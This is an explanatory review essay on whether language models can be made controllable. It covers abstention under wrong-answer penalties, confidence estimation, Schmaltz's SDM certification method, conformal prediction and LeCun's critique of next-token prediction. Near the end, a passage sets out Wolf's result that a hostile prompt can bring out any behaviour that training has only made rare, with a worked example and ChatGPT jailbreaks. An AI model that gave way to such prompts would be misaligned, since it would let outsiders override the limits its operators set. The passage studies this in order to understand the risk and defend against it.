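| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check reduced errors but lowered every model's score under ordinary accuracy scoring. Under open rubrics it improved every score, though the small gains at zero penalty come from a different procedure. Abstaining has no benefit at zero penalty, so the researchers had the model choose the better of its two answers instead.

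Stating the rule helped even without the check. When the researchers applied a penalty of 1 without telling the models, Grok 4 scored 0.02 and GPT-5 scored 0.05. When they stated the penalty, the scores rose to 0.22 and 0.18. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by never answering.

### Whether models respond to the stakes

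In all but one comparison, the four models abstained more as the stated threshold rose. Other researchers have found much smaller changes in abstention. Mohamadi and colleagues tested 11 frontier models on mathematics, medicine and science, telling them that a wrong answer would lose them between 1 and 100 points. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time while getting more than 10% of the answers wrong.

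*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result with ten models, which were also asked how confident they were. Neither their confidence nor their willingness to answer changed much as the penalty for wrong answers rose from 0.1 to 100. Scores improved when the researchers used each model's stated confidence to decide whether it should answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, GPT-5-mini's score rose from −0.54 to −0.09, averaged over penalties of 10 or more and scaled by their size.

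Wang and colleagues conclude that models have useful information about their own uncertainty but fail to act on it. On this exam, that information was also poor. GPT-4.1-mini reported 91% confidence on average, and its confidence typically differed from its accuracy by 84 percentage points. All ten models still scored below zero when the researchers applied the threshold for them.

The wording of the rule may explain some of the disagreement with Kalai and colleagues, who gave models the exact probability below which to abstain. Models given only the penalty have to work out the threshold. But Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, used the wording from the *Nature* paper on 12 versions of small open models and found that they barely responded to the threshold. Adding an instruction to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised abstention from 20% to 91%. With that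 instruction, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points.

If a clinic's assistant declined 91% of hard questions, the clinic might think the assistant was following the threshold when it was really reacting to the mention of abstaining. The clinic could find out only by changing the threshold and seeing whether the answers change.

Moon also gave the models the probability that their answer was right, so that they only had to compare it with the threshold. The threshold still barely affected their decisions. A larger model, Qwen3-14B, responded much better to a supplied probability, but on its own answers it abstained only 3.4 points more often at a threshold of 0.9 than at 0.5. Today's leading models may do better, since none of Moon's models was a frontier model and in three families the larger model used the supplied probability better.

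### Training models to follow a threshold

If prompting isn't enough, developers could train models to adjust when they abstain. The models that Mohamadi and colleagues trained with a fixed penalty learned to abstain selectively. On logic puzzles, for example, a model trained with a penalty of 1 abstained on about 60% of the hard ones and 10% of the easier ones, though with a penalty of 20 it learned to abstain on everything. When they trained a single model to read the penalty from its prompt, it adjusted in the right direction, but only weakly. Training with a fixed penalty would give the clinic either a cautious model or a bold one, but controllable abstention requires one model that can be both.

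Moon trained OLMo 3 7B on examples with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. At a threshold of 0.3, which was not in the training data, the model answered 17% of questions, compared with 31% at 0.5. It should have answered more at the lower threshold. Training on four thresholds corrected this, but neither version was robust. When Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt, the first version went from answering 1% of questions at a threshold of 0.75 to answering over 90%, and the second also went back to answering nearly everything. The clinic's limit of 100 words is a similar instruction.

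### A dial for longer answers

When a model writes a biography or a page of medical advice, it may have high confidence in some statements and low confidence in others. If it abstained from the whole text, the user would lose the high-confidence statements too. In *Factuality on Demand*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) let the user set a level of certainty, such as 90%, and train the model to leave out statements that fall below it. They call this factuality-controlled generation.

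The researchers made the training data from the model's own answers. Mistral-7B, a small open model, generated a biography, and GPT-4 split it into separate facts. Mistral then classified each fact as true or false, and the researchers used the probability it gave to "True" as its confidence. They removed the least confident facts one at a time until the share of facts that Wikipedia supported reached the requested level, and GPT-4 joined the remaining facts into a text. If seven of ten facts are right and the user wants 80%, removing one false fact gives 7/9, or 78%, and removing a second gives 7/8, or 88%. Repeating this for 500 people at up to ten levels produced about 3,700 examples. The researchers used 3,302 for training and the rest for development.

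The table shows how often biographies of 183 other people met the requested level.

| Method | 80% correct | 90% correct | 100% correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 15.9% | 5.5% | 0% |
| Request in the prompt only | 14.8% | 3.8% | 0% |
| Request in the prompt, after training | 18.7% | 12.6% | 23.6% |

Prompting alone did nothing useful, while training made the model respond to the request, though it still missed the target more than three-quarters of the time. Oddly, a user who wanted 90% would have succeeded more often by asking for 100%, because a biography with no errors also meets the 90% target, but the text would have been shorter. Gong and colleagues tested only English biographies and one model, which is now old.

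A model that is unsure of a fact could state it less precisely instead of leaving it out. If it isn't sure of a date, it could give the season, as in the preprint's example, "Sometime in autumn". *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* (2026) develops this idea by adjusting how specific each claim is instead of accepting or rejecting the whole answer.

### Whether models know what they don't know

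Penalties can work only if a model has some usable sign that it may be wrong. *Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) rejects the incentive account on these grounds, arguing that a model "does not choose between answering and not answering" because its architecture computes the next token and cannot withhold output.

This objection is insufficient because "I don't know" is also a series of tokens, and training can make it more likely after some questions than others. The models that Mohamadi and colleagues trained abstained mostly on the harder problems, so they must have had some signal of difficulty.

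A sense of difficulty is not quite self-knowledge, though. In Moon's experiment, OLMo learned to choose questions no better from labels based on its own confidence than from labels based on another model's. It seems to have learned which questions are hard for models in general. Qwen2.5-7B did choose better with its own labels, in a single training run. General difficulty would help the clinic with obscure diseases but not with a fact that one model happens to have missed. (Some methods estimate reliability without relying on the model's own statements.)

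### The price of saying "I don't know"

A cautious model also gives fewer right answers. In the mathematics experiment, a penalty of 10 cut wrong answers by about 9 percentage points, but it cut right answers by about 26, from 88.6% to roughly 63%. The cautious model is worth having only if a wrong answer does at least about three times as much harm as a right one does good. That is easily true of drug doses, but a student looking for practice problems might prefer the model that answers more often.

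Kalai and colleagues did not test whether users would accept more abstention. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), the people who rate answers for preference training often favour confident, fluent answers over hedged ones. If customers share this preference, a company that trains its model to abstain more may lose them to one that doesn't, regardless of what benchmarks reward. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question. An operator could set one in its instructions to the model, but this suits a clinic better than a general chatbot whose users want different things.

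### Whether scoring has changed

There are some signs that scoring is changing. Kalai and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6, which includes a "net score" that subtracts wrong answers from right ones. But when Google launched Gemini 3 in November 2025, two months after the preprint, it still used plain SimpleQA accuracy as a headline result.

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 two days after the *Nature* paper came out, too soon for the paper to have influenced the model. The website Live in the Future reports that GPT-5.5 set an accuracy record of 57% on a knowledge test called AA-Omniscience, but that when it didn't know the answer, it gave a confident wrong one nearly nine times out of ten. This fits the argument that a model can score high on accuracy without being cautious.

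Hallucination has declined without a general change in scoring, as Queen and Zou's retest of invented citations showed. Scoring by accuracy may have slowed the decline but did not prevent it.

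## The view that a model must know which answers to withhold

A clinic whose AI assistant is right 98% of the time still doesn't know which 2% of its answers are wrong. Allen Schmaltz, of the company Reexpress AI, treats this as the main obstacle to control in his essay *The Determinants of Controllable AGI*. Benchmark scores are averages over a whole test set, so they help a buyer choose between models but are almost no help in judging the answer a particular patient gets. Schmaltz argues that without a reliable estimate of whether each answer is correct, people have to check everything themselves and can't automate much.

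His remedy is selective classification, in which a system gives a verdict only when its estimated reliability passes a threshold and otherwise rejects the case. For the clinic, the verdict would be whether an answer follows the guidelines. The system could then withhold an answer without relying on the model to say "I don't know". In Moon's experiments, whether the model said this had little to do with the threshold it was given.

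When an answer is rejected, the software could retrieve more documents, break the question into smaller ones or ask another model before turning to a nurse.

Schmaltz defines an AI as controllable if it separates reducible from irreducible uncertainty in regions where outputs have high probability and almost no spread. Controllable AGI would do the same for any task, with the share of rejected outputs approaching zero. Schmaltz is concerned with which outputs a user can trust, unlike Cheng and colleagues, who ask which outputs a user can obtain. A system could meet his first definition while rejecting nearly everything, so its usefulness depends on how much it accepts.

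### Reducible and irreducible uncertainty

A low probability on a token doesn't always mean the model lacks knowledge. Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, imagine a model that writes "Vänern is the largest lake in the country of Finland" after giving "Finland" a probability of 5%. The lake is in Sweden, and a better-informed model would know that, so this uncertainty is reducible (epistemic). The same model might write "Sweden has beautiful lakes" after giving "lakes" 5%. The other 95% may have gone to words such as "landscapes" and "cities", which would also have made true sentences. More knowledge wouldn't settle which word comes next, so this uncertainty is irreducible (aleatoric). A program that flagged every unlikely token would flag both sentences.

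Ahdritz and colleagues tested whether a model's activations distinguish reducible from irreducible uncertainty. They looked for tokens where a small Llama model was unsure and a larger one was almost certain, and treated the small model's uncertainty there as reducible. A simple classifier trained on the small model's activations identified these tokens almost perfectly in Wikipedia text. It also did well on code and foreign languages without further training.

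This is good evidence that models contain usable signs of their own ignorance. But the larger model is only a stand-in for the truth, and the tests used equal numbers of both kinds of token. On realistic text, where the numbers are unequal, the classifiers missed too many cases to be practical.

### Average and conditional guarantees

Suppose 90% of patients' questions are routine and the assistant gets 99% of those right. The other 10% are about drug doses, and it gets only 59% of those right. Its overall accuracy is 95%, so a guarantee of 95% average accuracy would be true but would badly mislead a patient who asks about a dose.

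A guarantee for each individual question would be ideal, but known theorems rule this out unless one makes assumptions about the data. Schmaltz therefore aims for guarantees within groups. In *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Universal Verification* (2025), he sets a standard that he calls index-conditional calibration. For a threshold α, such as 95%, the outputs that the system accepts must satisfy

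P(verdict is right | verdict) ≥ α  and  P(verdict is right | truth) ≥ α

The left-hand condition means at least 95% of the answers labelled "correct" are correct, and at least 95% of those labelled "incorrect" are incorrect. The right-hand condition means the system correctly labels at least 95% of the good answers and at least 95% of the bad ones. Suppose the assistant gives 950 good answers and 50 bad ones, and a checker labels them all "correct". Its labels are right 95% of the time, but it fails the right-hand condition because it labels none of the bad answers "incorrect".

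A checker that rejects every case breaks neither condition. Among checkers that meet the standard, Schmaltz therefore prefers the one that rejects the fewest.

### How the SDM activation works

A classifier produces a score, called a logit, for each possible label. The usual way to turn logits into probabilities is the softmax function:

softmax(z)_i = e^(z_i) / Σ e^(z_c), summed over all labels c

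If the logits are 2 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect", softmax gives "correct" a probability of 0.88, whether the input resembles thousands of training examples or none.

Schmaltz (2025), in *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Activations*, replaces softmax with a function that takes the training data into account:

SDM(z)_i = (2 + q)^(d · z_i) / Σ (2 + q)^(d · z_c)

- Similarity, q, comes from listing the training examples from nearest to farthest. It counts how many in a row the classifier got right and gave the same label as the new input. The count stops at the first example that fails either test.
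- Distance, d, compares the gap between the new input and its nearest training example with the gaps for held-out examples. It is 1 if the input coincides with a training example and 0 if it is farther away than anything in the held-out data.
- Magnitude is the logit z_i, as in softmax.

With logits of 2 and 0, the formula gives these probabilities for "correct":

| Similarity q | Distance d | Probability of "correct" |
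|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 98 | 1 | 0.9999 |
| 98 | 0.1 | 0.72 |
| any | 0 | 0.50 |

The last row gives even odds, which is sensible for an input unlike anything in the data. The third row shows that many agreeing neighbours count for little if they are far away.

Schmaltz keeps the language model's weights fixed and trains a small additional network that compresses the model's final activations into 1,000 numbers. He measures the distance between inputs using these numbers, so an operator can look up the training examples nearest to any input. This makes a verdict easier to audit than if it came with only a probability.

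### The high-reliability region

A high SDM probability is not enough for acceptance. Schmaltz also combines similarity with the probability p of the predicted label:

q′ = min( q, (2 + q)^p )

In the table, the input with q = 98 and d = 1 has a q′ of 98, while the one with d = 0.1 has a q′ of about 27.

A search over held-out labelled examples then finds a cut-off for q′. It keeps only the examples above a trial cut-off, groups them by true label, and finds the 5th percentile of the probabilities assigned to the true label in each group. If this figure is below 0.95 for any label, the search raises the cut-off and tries again. Once every label passes, at least 95% of the remaining examples in each group have a probability of 0.95 or more for the correct label. Their verdicts must be right, because the two labels' probabilities add up to 1.

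The examples that remain define what Schmaltz calls the high-reliability region. The system accepts a new input if its q′ reaches the cut-off and the probability of its predicted label reaches the threshold for that label. When he used Phi-3.5, a small model from Microsoft, to classify film reviews, the cut-off was 52.2, which an input with a q′ of 98 would pass but one with 27 would not. Sometimes the search finds no cut-off, and the system rejects everything. The operator then knows that the model is too weak, or that there is too little data, for the requested level.

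The argument for 95% accuracy assumes that new inputs come from the same source as the held-out examples. When they don't, the system depends on q and d to reject unfamiliar inputs, and only experiments can show how well that works.

### Comparison with conformal prediction and other methods

Conformal prediction also uses held-out examples, but it returns a set of answers instead of one. If the new case comes from the same source as those examples, the set C(X) contains the right answer Y with a chosen probability:

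P( Y is in C(X) ) ≥ 1 − α

Here α is the accepted error rate, such as 5%. This guarantee is an average over all cases, and it can fail for the cases a user would act on. Suppose a clinic asks 100 yes-or-no questions at a 95% guarantee, and the method returns both "yes" and "no" for 40 of them. Those 40 pairs contain the right answer, so any errors fall among the other 60. With five errors, only 55 of the 60 single answers are right, or 92%. If the method returned both answers for 90 questions, five errors would mean that half of the ten single answers were wrong.

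Schmaltz compared SDM with conformal prediction and several other methods at a 95% threshold. He trained the classifiers on film reviews and tested them on 1,583 more reviews, then on 4,750 social media posts, which differ in topic, style and length. For a separate task, he trained classifiers on true and false statements built from templates and tested them on 245 statements that a language model wrote. The table shows accuracy on the accepted cases for Phi-3.5, with the approximate share accepted in brackets.

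| Method | Film reviews | Social media posts | Factual statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5's own softmax | 93% (98%) | 78% (96%) | 84% (97%) |
| Temperature scaling | 99% (83%) | 87% (7%) | 88% (36%) |
| Conformal prediction | 98% (90%) | 68% (31%) | 79% (52%) |
| Bayesian last layer | 99% (82%) | 94% (7%) | 88% (38%) |
| SDM | 99% (68%) | 100% (under 2%) | 100% (12%) |

Temperature scaling uses a single setting to adjust how sharp all the probabilities are, and a Bayesian last layer treats the final weights as uncertain. Every method except the first uses a small added network like the one in SDM.

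The other added-network methods did well on reviews but fell below 95% on both of the other tests. SDM stayed above 95% by rejecting nearly everything unfamiliar. Another method might have done as well with a stricter threshold, since the Bayesian method was already at 94% on the posts. But to set that threshold, an operator would need to know in advance that the inputs had changed, and the clinic may not notice when its patients start asking different kinds of questions.

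The perfect scores also rest on few cases. SDM accepted about 29 of the 245 statements, all of them true, and getting all 29 right is consistent with a real accuracy as low as 90%. With Mixtral, a larger model, SDM found no reliable region for the statements at 95% and rejected them all. At 94% it accepted about a fifth of them and was right on 96% of those, but only 80% of the ones it labelled false were false.

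*Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (2026) presents a newer conformal method, which aims to control risk among the cases that a system selects. It adjusts for changed inputs by estimating how much more common each kind has become. The method kept risk under control in three simulated shifts, but the simulations created each shift by dropping some of the original examples, so the new data contained nothing that the old data could not have contained. Inputs of a new kind, such as questions about an illness that first appeared last month, would be a harder test.

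### Certifying a model's own output

Sentiment and true-or-false labels are far from the text an assistant writes. Schmaltz (2025), in *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Language Models*, came closer by having models follow an instruction and then trying to certify the result. The models had to put the last three words of a sentence in order, for example by completing "Neat plans" with "fail", "luck" and "without". An answer counted as right only if it matched the original sentence exactly.

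In a revised version of the study, he tested Phi-3.5 and Gemma-4-E2B, a small Google model, with a threshold of 99%. He fine-tuned each model in two ways. Plain fine-tuning used only correct sentences. The other method, which he calls contrastive masking, also used wrong ones, and every sentence ended with a tag marking whether it followed the instruction. For wrong sentences, the training loss counted only the tag, so the model learned to recognise bad answers without being trained to write them.

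The table shows the results for the first training run of each model on 2,000 sentences from Wikipedia. The certified shares are averages over six separately trained estimators.

| Model | Answers that were right | Certified as right | Certified as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5, untuned | 27% | 0% | 0% |
| Phi-3.5, plain fine-tuning | 92% | 0.03% | 0.02% |
| Phi-3.5, contrastive | 93% | 9.1% | 0.1% |
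| Gemma, untuned | 0.2% | 0.2% | 63% |
| Gemma, plain fine-tuning | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma, contrastive | 94% | 4.9% | 0.1% |

Plain fine-tuning turned Phi-3.5 from a poor model into a good one, yet almost none of its answers could be certified, because the estimator often missed the few that were still wrong. With rejection turned off, it identified 95% of the right answers but only 56% of the wrong ones, and the high-reliability region must meet the threshold for both. Contrastive training made wrong answers somewhat easier to identify, which raised the certified share to about 9%.

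Untuned Gemma had the opposite problem. It got nothing right on another test set, the 720 "Harvard sentences" that engineers use to test speech equipment, but the system still accepted 63% of its answers, correctly classifying every one of them as wrong. A clinic could use such verdicts to discard bad answers but would have nothing to send to patients. In his essay, Schmaltz recommends choosing the model with the most accepted outputs at a given threshold. Taken literally, this rule would favour untuned Gemma over the fine-tuned versions, so it makes more sense to count only the outputs certified as right.

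Some answers counted as errors were acceptable. On the Harvard sentences, one contrastively trained Phi-3.5 model's certified answers were 94% accurate, below the 99% target. All the errors came from two responses. One was "Soap can wash away most dirt", where the original had "away" at the end. The other correctly capitalised "June", which was lower case in the original.

On 60-word sentences, much longer than most in the training data, the contrastively trained Phi-3.5 was still right about 90% of the time, but the system accepted at most 0.05% of its answers. This avoided false assurances, but it also left many correct answers uncertified. In the clinic, a change in how patients write could send nearly every question to a nurse, even if the assistant was still answering well.

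The share certified also depends heavily on the set-up. The first version of the study used a 95% threshold and accepted 55% to 73% of the fine-tuned models' answers on the Wikipedia sentences. The revised study accepted only 9.5% of the contrastively trained Phi-3.5's answers even when it included every region down to 95%, so the first version's lower threshold doesn't explain the difference. The first version retrained all the model's weights, while the revised one trained a small set of added weights, and the estimators differed too. The revised study also ran a control with prepared right and wrong sentences instead of the models' own answers, and certified 72% to 82% of those sentences for the contrastively trained models. Scrambled sentences are probably easier to spot than a good model's near misses, which are the errors a clinic most needs to catch.

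### Giving a vaguer answer instead

If a system can certify so few exact answers, it could fall back on less precise ones, such as a season instead of a date. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (Jiang, Liu and Van Durme, 2025) applies conformal methods to how specific an answer is. A vaguer claim covers a set of possible answers, and "I don't know" covers every possible answer.

One method samples 100 answers to each question from Llama-3-8B, groups them by meaning and starts with the most common group. It then adds the groups closest in meaning, step by step, and GPT-4o writes a claim that fits each larger set. The method uses labelled questions to determine how large the set must be for the claims to be true at the rate the user wants. For example, the model wrongly gave Kyiv as the birthplace of the singer Pepi Litman, but a broader version, "a major cultural and historical center of Ukraine",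 was right.

The guarantee held on test questions from two datasets. On SimpleQA, where the small model's confidence was usually low, vaguer answers improved accuracy far more than abstaining did. They were also true more often than GPT-4o's exact answers, though a vague claim is easier to get right. Jiang and colleagues also found that the claims became steadily less informative as the required confidence rose.

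This trade suits some questions better than others. A patient who asks when the flu clinic starts can use the answer "in early autumn", but for one who asks how much medicine to take, "a small dose" is useless and possibly dangerous. The guarantee is also an average over questions, so a model could meet it with poor results on doses if its results on opening hours were good enough.

### What a certified answer would still leave open

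Schmaltz's plan to retry after a rejection could weaken the guarantee. Suppose a checker wrongly certifies 1% of bad answers, and the model can't answer a certain question correctly. If the software retries until an answer passes, and the attempts are independent, the chance that a bad answer passes within 20 attempts is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%. An operator would have to calibrate the whole procedure, including the retries.

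The correct answer to a familiar question can also change. If the recommended vaccine schedule changes, the old answer still has many agreeing neighbours, so SDM could certify it with high confidence. Schmaltz acknowledges that detecting such a change requires outside information. Once the clinic knew about the change, it could respond without retraining by adding examples of the old answer, labelled wrong, to the stored data, which would lower the similarity count for similar answers.

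Like steering, SDM needs a model's activations, which operators who rent a model usually can't see. *Introspectable, Updatable, and Uncertainty-aware Classification of Language Model Instruction-following* (Schmaltz, 2026) offers software that passes a closed model's output through an open model and uses the open model's activations. Schmaltz considers this more reliable than asking a model how confident it is, but less robust than using the closed model's own activations. The software comes with more than two million labelled examples, though a clinic would still need some of its own.

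The evidence for SDM comes from Schmaltz's own experiments, which used small or old models and tasks with clear right answers. He also has a commercial interest in the result, since *Reexpress*, a 2024 workshop paper, presents a data-analysis product built on an early version of the method. He has published his code, so others can check the results.

His claims have become more modest over time, and the narrower claims fit the results better. An early version of *Universal Verification* began "We solve the neural network robustness problem", and a later one changed "solve" to "address". The paper on SDM activations says that no method can stay calibrated under every shift. The first version of the word-ordering study introduced a new training loss and credited it with raising the share of accepted answers. The revision leaves out that loss and describes its findings as initial.

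## The view that next-word predictors cannot be made controllable

Schmaltz keeps the language model and tries to catch its bad answers, but Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, would replace it. In his lecture slides *Objective-Driven AI*, LeCun (2024) calls models that write one token after another "doomed" and "not controllable". He repeated the claim in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*. He also has a commercial interest in the alternative, since his company, AMI Labs, had raised over $1 billion by April 2026 (Brown University, 2026).

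### How errors compound

LeCun pictures all possible texts as a tree that branches at every token, with correct answers on only some of the branches. If each token leaves those branches with probability e, independently and beyond repair, a text of n tokens is correct with probability

P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

With e = 0.001 and n = 1,000, this gives 0.999^1000, or about 37%. It falls to 14% at 2,000 tokens and to about one in 22,000 at 10,000 tokens. The clinic's 100-word answers, roughly 130 tokens each, would be right 88% of the time.

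Better training can lower e, but LeCun argues in a thread reproduced on the Japanese page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* that it can't eliminate the problem. By the formula, cutting e to a tenth allows a text only about ten times as long with the same chance of success.

LeCun has himself called independence a strong assumption, as Sawtell-Rickson (2025) notes in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*. Dropping it doesn't necessarily help the models, though, because early errors can cause later ones. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) offers a rough model of this, in which the chance of failure at step t is

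q_t ≈ q · (1 + c)^(t−1)

q is the failure rate when everything so far is right, and c is the amount each earlier error adds to that rate. If both are 0.001, a text of 1,000 steps contains about 1.7 errors on average, compared with 1 if earlier errors had no effect. The paper doesn't estimate c from data, so the size of the effect in real models remains open.

### Planning against explicit objectives

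LeCun wants a system that works out the consequences of its actions before it acts. One module estimates the current state of the world, and a second, the world model, predicts how each action would change it. A task objective measures how far the predicted result is from the goal, while guardrail objectives penalise unsafe states along the way. The system then searches for the actions a₁, …, a_n that minimise

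task cost(s_n) + Σ guardrail cost(s_t),  where s_t = world model(s_{t−1}, a_t)

In LeCun's example of a trip from New York to Paris, the task cost is the distance to Paris. A high-level plan has the airport as a subgoal, and a lower-level plan covers leaving the building and finding a taxi.

The clinic could then add a guardrail against doses that aren't in its guidelines, and the system would apply it to every reply, whatever the patient had typed. LeCun describes such systems as controllable "by design, not by fine-tuning".

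The clinic would still need a function that scores whether a reply stays within the guidelines. A function learned from examples would make mistakes, and a search for the best score could find replies that score well because of those mistakes, much as training against a reward model can produce texts that it overrates. The world model also uses its own predictions as input to predict several steps ahead, so its errors could compound too. LeCun's design allows for uncertainty by planning for the average or the worst case, but this protects the clinic only if the world model includes the worst case among its predictions.

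### What tests on language have found

For the world model, LeCun proposes a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). When part of an input is missing, JEPA predicts a representation of that part (a list of numbers that encodes its content) rather than the part itself. The method works well for images, video and audio.

JEPA in its pure form fails on text. Dinh and Vo (2026), in *The JEPA Paradox in Language*, trained a text JEPA on 3 million sentences. Its representations scored 50% on judging whether film reviews were positive and 33% on a three-way test of whether one sentence follows from another, both no better than guessing. BERT, an older model trained to give probabilities for hidden words, scored 82% and 60% after training on the same amount of text.

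Dinh and Vo explain that a gap in a sentence often has several good completions. Suppose "Take the tablet ___ meals" could continue with "before" or "after", each half the time. A next-word predictor can assign each word a probability of 50%. A JEPA that minimises squared error has to return a single point, and the best one is the average of the two representations, which may correspond to neither word. The network can also reduce its error by giving both words nearly the same representation, which destroys the distinction a patient needs. Dinh and Vo don't rule out predictive methods for language, but conclude that such methods must represent the alternatives separately.

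The more successful designs keep next-token prediction and add a JEPA term to it. Huang, LeCun and Balestriero (2025), in *LLM-JEPA*, used pairs of texts with the same content, such as a description in English and the matching code. Their loss is

next-token loss + λ · distance( predicted representation of the code, actual representation of the code )

The table shows the accuracy of Llama-3.2-1B, a small model, after fine-tuning with and without the added term.

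| Task | Next-token loss only | With the JEPA term |
|---|---|---|
| Text-search patterns from English descriptions | 57.3% | 71.5% |
| School mathematics problems | 32.4% | 36.4% |
| Database queries | 47.5% | 50.6% |

The gain was much smaller for OLMo-2-1B, which already scored 87.1% on the first task and rose to 87.5%. After fine-tuning without the next-token loss, the model produced only empty outputs.

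LLM-JEPA needs paired texts and about three times the computing power in training. *Semantic Tube Prediction* (Huang, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) removes both requirements by training the network's internal states to move in a nearly straight line as it reads a text, and it outperformed LLM-JEPA. *ER-JEPA* (Pu, Fan and Lian, 2026) improved on LLM-JEPA across four datasets by replaying stored training pairs. *DLLM-JEPA* applies the idea to diffusion language models, which fill in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right, and reports a gain of 1.8 percentage points on school mathematics.

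These are useful improvements in training, but none of the systems plans its answer. They generate text much as before, without a task objective or a guardrail, so the results are little evidence for or against LeCun's claim about control. The two approaches may also differ less than he suggests. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) shows that next-token prediction has the form of a JEPA whose two views are the start of a text and its continuation. According to the paper, these are poor views because they share the author's wording and style as well as the content.

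Energy-based models come closer to the planning idea. They assign each possible output a number, called its energy, which should be low when the output fits the input, and then search for a low-energy output. In *NRGPT*, Dehmamy, Hoover and Saha (2025) built a version of GPT on this principle that performed well on Shakespeare and ordinary web text. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) reports that another system, IRED, solved Sudoku puzzles harder than those it had trained on.

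Sudoku has exact rules, which makes it easier to learn an energy that identifies right answers. On arithmetic, *Reasoning as Energy Minimization over Structured Latent Trajectories* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.073 between the final energy and the size of the error. A system like that can minimize its energy and still be wrong. Searching also doesn't require a new kind of model, because running the search several times and keeping the lowest-energy output is a form of best-of-N sampling, which operators can already do with a next-word predictor and a separate scorer.

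### Whether every model must hallucinate

Other researchers have tried to prove that no improvement will be enough to stop models hallucinating. In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) define hallucination as any disagreement between a model and a function that gives the right answer to every question. They assume a computer could calculate both. No language model can learn every such function, so a model used as a general problem solver must get some answers wrong.

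The usual proof lists all the models and a series of questions. It defines the right answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's answer, the right answer to question 2 as something other than model 2's, and so on, so every model is wrong at least once. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) proves a stronger version, in which a single set of right answers makes every model wrong on infinitely many questions.

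This supports LeCun less than it seems to, because the stronger result holds for any architecture, algorithm or training data, and so would also apply to a planning system that ran on a computer. The proof also relies on correct answers defined so that the models get them wrong, whereas the right answers to patients' questions don't depend on what any model would answer. And the result gives no error rate, unlike the statistical bound on errors after pretraining. A model could answer any finite list of questions correctly from a stored table and still fail on infinitely many others that nobody asks.

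The theorem also depends on which replies count as acceptable. If "I don't know" is acceptable for every question, a model can avoid making false statements by abstaining, so the limit applies only to systems that must answer.

### Behaviours that training makes rare

*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, 2023) proves that if a model has any chance of showing a behaviour, some prompt can bring it out, and longer prompts can make it more likely. Training that makes a bad behaviour rare without removing it therefore leaves the model unsafe against an adversary.

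The proof treats the model as a mixture of a well-behaved component and a badly behaved one. It assumes their text differs enough that each sentence of a hostile prompt can shift weight towards the bad component. Suppose training has reduced that component's weight to 0.1%, and each sentence the attacker adds is twice as likely under the bad component as under the good one. The odds in favour of the bad component double with every sentence, so it has about 51% of the weight after 10 sentences and 97% after 15.

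A real model may not divide so neatly, and such a prompt may be hard to find even if it exists. But users found many that worked on ChatGPT, which Wolf cites as evidence. An operator can limit prompt length, since five such sentences would raise the weight to only about 3%, and can block outputs with a separate program. The theorem also doesn't apply to tokens that constrained decoding rules out.

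LeCun's argument is about a failure of control in which the clinic can't reliably get the answer it wants, while Wolf's is about one in which an outsider can get an answer the clinic has forbidden. Wolf's result supports LeCun's preference for guardrails that operate at the time of use, but an operator can also put such guardrails around a next-word predictor.

### When errors can be repaired

The compounding formula describes a text that nobody revises. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) objects that models now write coherent texts of several pages and often correct themselves partway through. It attributes this to errors being concentrated in a small number of key tokens, k out of n:

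P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k · (1 − e_non)^(n−k)

Concentrating errors in fewer tokens doesn't by itself make a correct text more likely. If the one expected error in 1,000 tokens is spread over just 90 of them, the chance of a correct text is still about 37%. The revised formula gives more reason for hope only if the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text, or if someone can find those tokens and check them.

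Recovering from errors makes a larger difference. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts LeCun's algebra but proposes testing it against a model in which a text can go off track and return. Miranda reports no results yet, but if, for example, a text goes off track with probability 0.001 per token and recovers with probability 0.05, the probability that it is on track levels off at about 98% (0.05/0.051) as the text grows. This is enough when only the final answer matters, but a patient may act on the first half of a reply before reaching the correction.

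An outside checker can also help correct errors. If it catches 99% of them as they occur and the model fixes those, the effective error rate falls from 0.001 to 0.00001 per token, and the chance that a 1,000-token text is correct rises from 37% to 99%.

The timing of the check matters for long texts. Suppose the checker looks only at finished texts and rejects 99% of the incorrect ones, and the model starts again after each rejection. At 1,000 tokens, about 98% of accepted texts are correct. At 10,000 tokens, the model so rarely writes a correct text that fewer than 1% of accepted texts are correct, whereas checking during generation would still make about 90% of them correct.

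In August 2026 Claude produced a complete formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, working largely autonomously, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*. It wrote 13 million lines in Lean, a language whose software checks every step of a proof, and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that the finished proof has no unproved gaps and relies only on Lean's three standard axioms. Even if each line were a single token and only one token in a million were wrong, LeCun's formula would put the chance of a text that long being correct at about two in a million.

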